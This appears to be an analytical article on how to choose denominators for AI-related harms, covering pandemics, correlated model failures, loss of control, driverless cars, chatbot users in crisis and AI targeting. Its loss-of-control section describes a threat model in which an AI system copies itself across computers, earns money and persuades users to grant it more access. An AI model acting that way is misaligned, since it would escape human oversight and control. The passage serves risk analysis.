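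| Harm | Channel | What could stop it | Main denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered contagious virus | contact between people, and travel | quarantine, vaccines | world |
| Fault in a widely shared model | the services built on it | separate systems, staff who can take over | people who depend on those services |
| Loss of control of an advanced system | networks and equipment the system can use | limits on its access | world if nobody can contain it, otherwise the people affected |
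| Driverless car crash | the vehicle | the size of the fleet and its service area | miles driven |
| Harmful chatbot replies | conversations | the number of users in crisis | users in crisis, beside the absolute number |
| AI-assisted targeting | weapons | their range and the limits of the fighting | population of the combat zone |

### An engineered pandemic

A contagious respiratory virus is the clearest candidate for the world denominator. Travellers can carry it across any border before anyone recognises it. Influenza reached almost every inhabited place in 1918, even without passenger aircraft.

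The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025.

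The experts also considered a world in which AI let half of all non-experts make live influenza virus. Their median estimate for that world was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies guarded their models against misuse and the law made sellers of synthetic genetic material screen customers and orders.

A laboratory trial then gave a less alarming result. In the trial, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete biology tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimated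 probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial is better evidence about practical skill than a written test, but it used mid-2025 models and provides little evidence about newer ones. Neither study measured deaths. The second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so an outbreak could have qualified with far fewer than 100,000 deaths.

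A threshold of 100,000 deaths is about 0.0012% of the world's population. The 10% threshold that researchers often use for a global catastrophe is 8,300 times higher. An epidemic confined to one city of 5 million people could reach the lower threshold by killing 2% of them.

If the 0.3% held every year until 2100, the chance of at least one epidemic above 100,000 deaths would be about 20%. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, with medians of 3% among biorisk experts and 0.8% among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. These figures imply that roughly one in seven to one in 25 epidemics above 100,000 deaths would also kill a tenth of humanity. The surveys used different people and somewhat different definitions, so the ratio could easily be several times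 too high or too low. The two groups of forecasters disagreed much more about extinction, which the biorisk experts put at 1% and the superforecasters at 0.01%.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI capabilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or 0.017% of the world's population. Most of that average probably comes from a few much larger epidemics.

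The world denominator makes sense for a contagious biological agent, but not for one that doesn't spread from person to person. Anthrax released in a city can kill only people who come into contact with the spores, so the exposed population is local however the attacker learned to make it. Contagious outbreaks can be contained, as SARS was in 2003, but a forecaster can't count on that when the pathogen is new and possibly designed to spread. The scenarios for reach can account for the chance that the outbreak stays small.

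### Many services built on one model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a few models underpin applications with billions of users in total, in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. A fault in one model can appear at once in every application built on it. Researchers call this reliance on a few models an *algorithmic monoculture*, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy.

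An AI monoculture, in which many institutions use the same model, can be far more dangerous than a mix of models even if the average number of failures is the same. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any day. An average of ten hospitals then fail per day, whether or not the faults are independent. If they are independent, about ten hospitals fail on a typical day, and 50 failures in a day would practically never happen. If all the hospitals use one model and its faults strike everywhere at once, all 1,000 fail on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

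Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Write p for the chance that a hospital fails, n for the number of hospitals, and ρ for the correlation between any two hospitals' failures. The share of hospitals that fail on a given day then has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ] )

With p at 1% and 1,000 hospitals, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points if ρ is zero, 3.2 points if ρ is 0.1 and 9.9 points if ρ is 1. With 100,000 hospitals, it falls to 0.03 points if ρ is zero, because independent faults average out, but only to 3.1 points if ρ is 0.1, because some faults are shared.

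*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes the same prediction about groups of AI agents, but its experiments, in simulated financial markets, did not test how the risk changes with the number of agents. In those experiments, two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weaker models from the same company, so a hospital that switches suppliers may gain less independence than it expects.

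The best measurements of shared errors come from tests with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
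| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who had never met would often choose the same one. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of monoculture depends on what the researcher assumes independence would look like, and on which models and questions they include. Choosing the models is like choosing a denominator, since a leaderboard full of near-copies of one model would show a lot of agreement even if hospitals and banks used none of them.

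Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each firm ranked them with a language model chosen at random, about 20% got no interviews.

Theory suggests that this need not harm applicants on average. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that firms under a monoculture hire a similar number of workers, and that applicants who get offers have more to choose from. The number of jobs lost could be zero even if the same people were rejected every time. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had reached a gloomier conclusion in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their argument that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier,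 independent judgements would.

Insurers that use the same model can also have different outcomes. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that insurers adapt the same model to different data and hold different risks, so one error can cost them very different amounts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that three providers hold about 80% of the market but notes that each maintains several families of models, which fail in different ways. But changing vendors doesn't help an insurer if both vendors build on the same model, and *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that individual firms can't see how much of their sector shares a dependency.

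When a faulty AI model could affect users worldwide, the most useful denominator is the people who depend on it to survive and have no fallback. The world population is less useful because most people could not die from the fault. Suppose the model powers services with 2 billion users, and one user in 10,000 depends on it for something that would kill them if it went wrong for a day. Even if all 200,000 of those people died, they would be only 0.0024% of the world population. However, nobody has an inventory of such people, so any number for them would be a guess.

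### The CrowdStrike outage

The share of devices affected by a failure can badly understate exposure, as a software failure unrelated to AI shows. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet the disruption reached air travel, health care and banking, according to CRN's *Microsoft*. Doan and Day (2024) drew the same contrast between scale and share in their headline, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows Devices*.

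Microsoft's explanation was that many businesses that run critical services use CrowdStrike. A hypothetical airport has 4,000 computers, 40 of which run check-in. If those 40 fail, 1% of the computers are down but 100% of departing passengers are stuck. If the other 3,960 fail instead, office work would be disrupted but passengers could still check in.

Dividing by the number of devices is misleading because the people harmed may not own the ones that failed, as was true of most passengers affected by the CrowdStrike outage. A model's share of users or queries would mislead in the same way. If 1% of AI queries go to a particular model, the number of people who depend on it could be very small or very large.

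The CrowdStrike update also had limits that an AI fault might lack. It hit only Windows machines running the company's software, and a crashed computer is easy to notice, whereas a model could give plausible but wrong answers for weeks. Recovery still took a lot of work, and Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand.

### Loss of control

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed definition, so it sorted published scenarios by *severity* (how many people the event affects and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt), and proposed three grades. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty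 and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The world denominator is the only sensible one for the strict grade, because an event that kills everyone has a death fraction of 100% in every population. There is also a good argument for using it in forecasts of less extreme cases, because a system that could copy itself between computers, earn money and persuade people to help it would not be confined to the country where it started. It might also act faster than governments could coordinate.

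The argument against using the world population is that a system can use only what people have connected it to, at least at first. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting the setting in which a system works, the resources it can reach and the actions it is allowed to take. Each of these limits could bound the exposed population. If a system that manages one country's electricity grid goes wrong and has no access to anything else, the exposed population is the people who depend on that grid. Stix and colleagues also warn that an advanced system might persuade its users to give it more access, so a forecaster should not treat today's permissions as a fixed boundary.

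Deaths capture only part of a harm's severity and persistence. If an AI system took permanent control without killing anyone, the death fraction would be zero despite the harm. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. They use economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, call the boundaries between their grades inexact, and do not estimate how likely any scenario is.

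The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most recent estimates of the risk of a worldwide AI disaster, from a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe above the 10% threshold.

| Catastrophe by the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
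| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. For rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The forecasts cover every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, including engineered pandemics, so we can't infer from them how likely loss of control is by itself.

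The forecasters who thought a death toll of 10% of humanity was unlikely often expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Whether loss of control belongs with the worldwide harms depends largely on whether they are right. Most failures will stay contained if a warning event comes early enough and governments act on it, but if the first serious failure is also the fastest, there may be no smaller one to learn from.

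### Driverless cars

A driverless car can hurt only the people in it and near it. Distance driven is the best measure of their exposure, because a fleet that drives twice as far has about twice as many chances to hit someone. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

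| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

At the human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death. It had about three.

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires from driverless car operators. It publishes the report numbers so that others can check the counts, and its methods have passed peer review. The regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards.

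Where the cars drive also matters. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco comparison and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would mislead in both. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. The human comparison excludes freeways, and the results don't show how the cars perform in snow, which hardly falls in any of the five areas.

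Two rates are also comparable only if they count the same thing. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 would make its cars look about 1.8 times as dangerous as they are.

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven far enough to establish one. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so an average driver covering Waymo's distance would be involved in perhaps three or four deaths. With so few deaths, one or two more or fewer would change the rate a lot.

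Crashes per mile don't show whether Waymo reduces the total number of people hurt, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. At the rates in the table, Waymo prevents more injury crashes than it causes if at least 18% of its miles replace human driving (0.67 / 3.77). Waymo argues on its page that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but that doesn't follow from its figures.

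Past rates also can't show what would happen if a faulty software update made many cars fail together. Even then, the size of the fleet would limit the death toll. A world denominator would make sense only if one company's software drove a large share of the world's cars, and then the correlation between their failures would matter as much as the rate per mile.

### Chatbot users in crisis

Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but only a small minority are likely to be seriously harmed by a bad reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of trouble in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied two of those shares by 800 million weekly users to get numbers of people. The same method gives the number in the last row.

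| Sign | Share of weekly users | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures count people whose conversations show such signs, not deaths, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the replies helpful. The rows can't be added together because some people appear in more than one. A weekly share can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly one either, since the same people may return. The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show them every week, to 7.8%, if different people do each week.

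Even the weekly shares are uncertain, because any method of finding rare conversations also flags some by mistake. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million are at risk, and a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The reported share would be 0.22% instead of 0.15%, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change substantially.

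Combining these numbers with OpenAI's test results would also be a mistake. OpenAI's updated model followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time on a set of conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Applying the other 9% to 1.2 million people would therefore give an unsupported estimate of 108,000 bad replies a week.

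A report on a product like this should give both the rate among users and the absolute number of deaths, because they are useful for different purposes. If bad replies caused one additional death a week for every 100,000 people in the suicidal-planning row, that would be 12 deaths a week, or 624 a year.

| Denominator | People | Weekly death fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users showing signs of suicidal planning | 1.2 million | 0.001% |
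| All weekly users | 800 million | 0.0000015% |
| World | 8.3 billion | 0.00000014% |

The last two rows make the harm look negligible, though 624 deaths a year would be a scandal. But the absolute number can mislead too. A small companion app with 80,000 users that caused two deaths a week would kill fewer people in total, but its death rate per user would be nearly 1,700 times higher. A regulator with limited staff has reason to investigate both companies, and would miss one if it looked at only one column.

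The numerator should be excess deaths, as in a pandemic. The Australian Psychological Society describes a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Such cases warrant investigation, but counting them can't show how many people would have died without the chatbot or how many it helped to keep alive. That would require comparing users with similar people who didn't use it.

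### AI-assisted targeting

Software that helps an army choose targets can harm only people within reach of that army's weapons. The population of the combat zone is therefore a better denominator than the population of the warring countries, which would include civilians living safely a thousand miles away. The denominator should include everyone in the zone, since strikes also kill bystanders.

Suppose an army's software lists 20,000 people as fighters in a territory of 2 million, and 10% of the entries are wrong. The 2,000 people wrongly listed are 10% of the list, 0.1% of the territory and about 0.00002% of the world. The 10% measures how accurate the software is, and the 0.1% measures a resident's risk of being listed by mistake. More accurate software could lower the first figure but raise the second if the army used it to list many more people.

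Deciding which deaths belong in the numerator is much harder than choosing the denominator. In Gaza, where press reports in 2024 described Israeli software that proposed targets, the health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025, about 3% of a pre-war population of roughly 2.2 million. The ministry's count doesn't separate out deaths from strikes that software helped to choose, and Israel's army has said that such systems are only tools for its human analysts. The 3% is a death fraction for the war. Calculating one for the software would require knowing which strikes would have happened without it.

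Other armies can buy or copy the same software, so the technology is global, but the harm remains local to each war. A worldwide total would add up the harm in separate combat zones and would not mean that everyone was exposed.

### Is there a death toll to divide yet?

In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. They evidently assumed that none had happened yet.

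No death toll clearly attributed to AI comes near 830,000, or 0.01% of the world's population, though some people may hold targeting software responsible for a share of recent war deaths. Forecasts of worldwide catastrophe therefore can't be checked against an AI disaster of comparable size, whereas Waymo's injury rates come from recorded crashes.

The event could also pass the threshold on damage alone, without any deaths to express as a fraction. If it does kill people, they will probably be in one place or depend on one system. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If a failed water system killed 50 people in a town of 100,000, the figure to report first would be 0.05% of the town.
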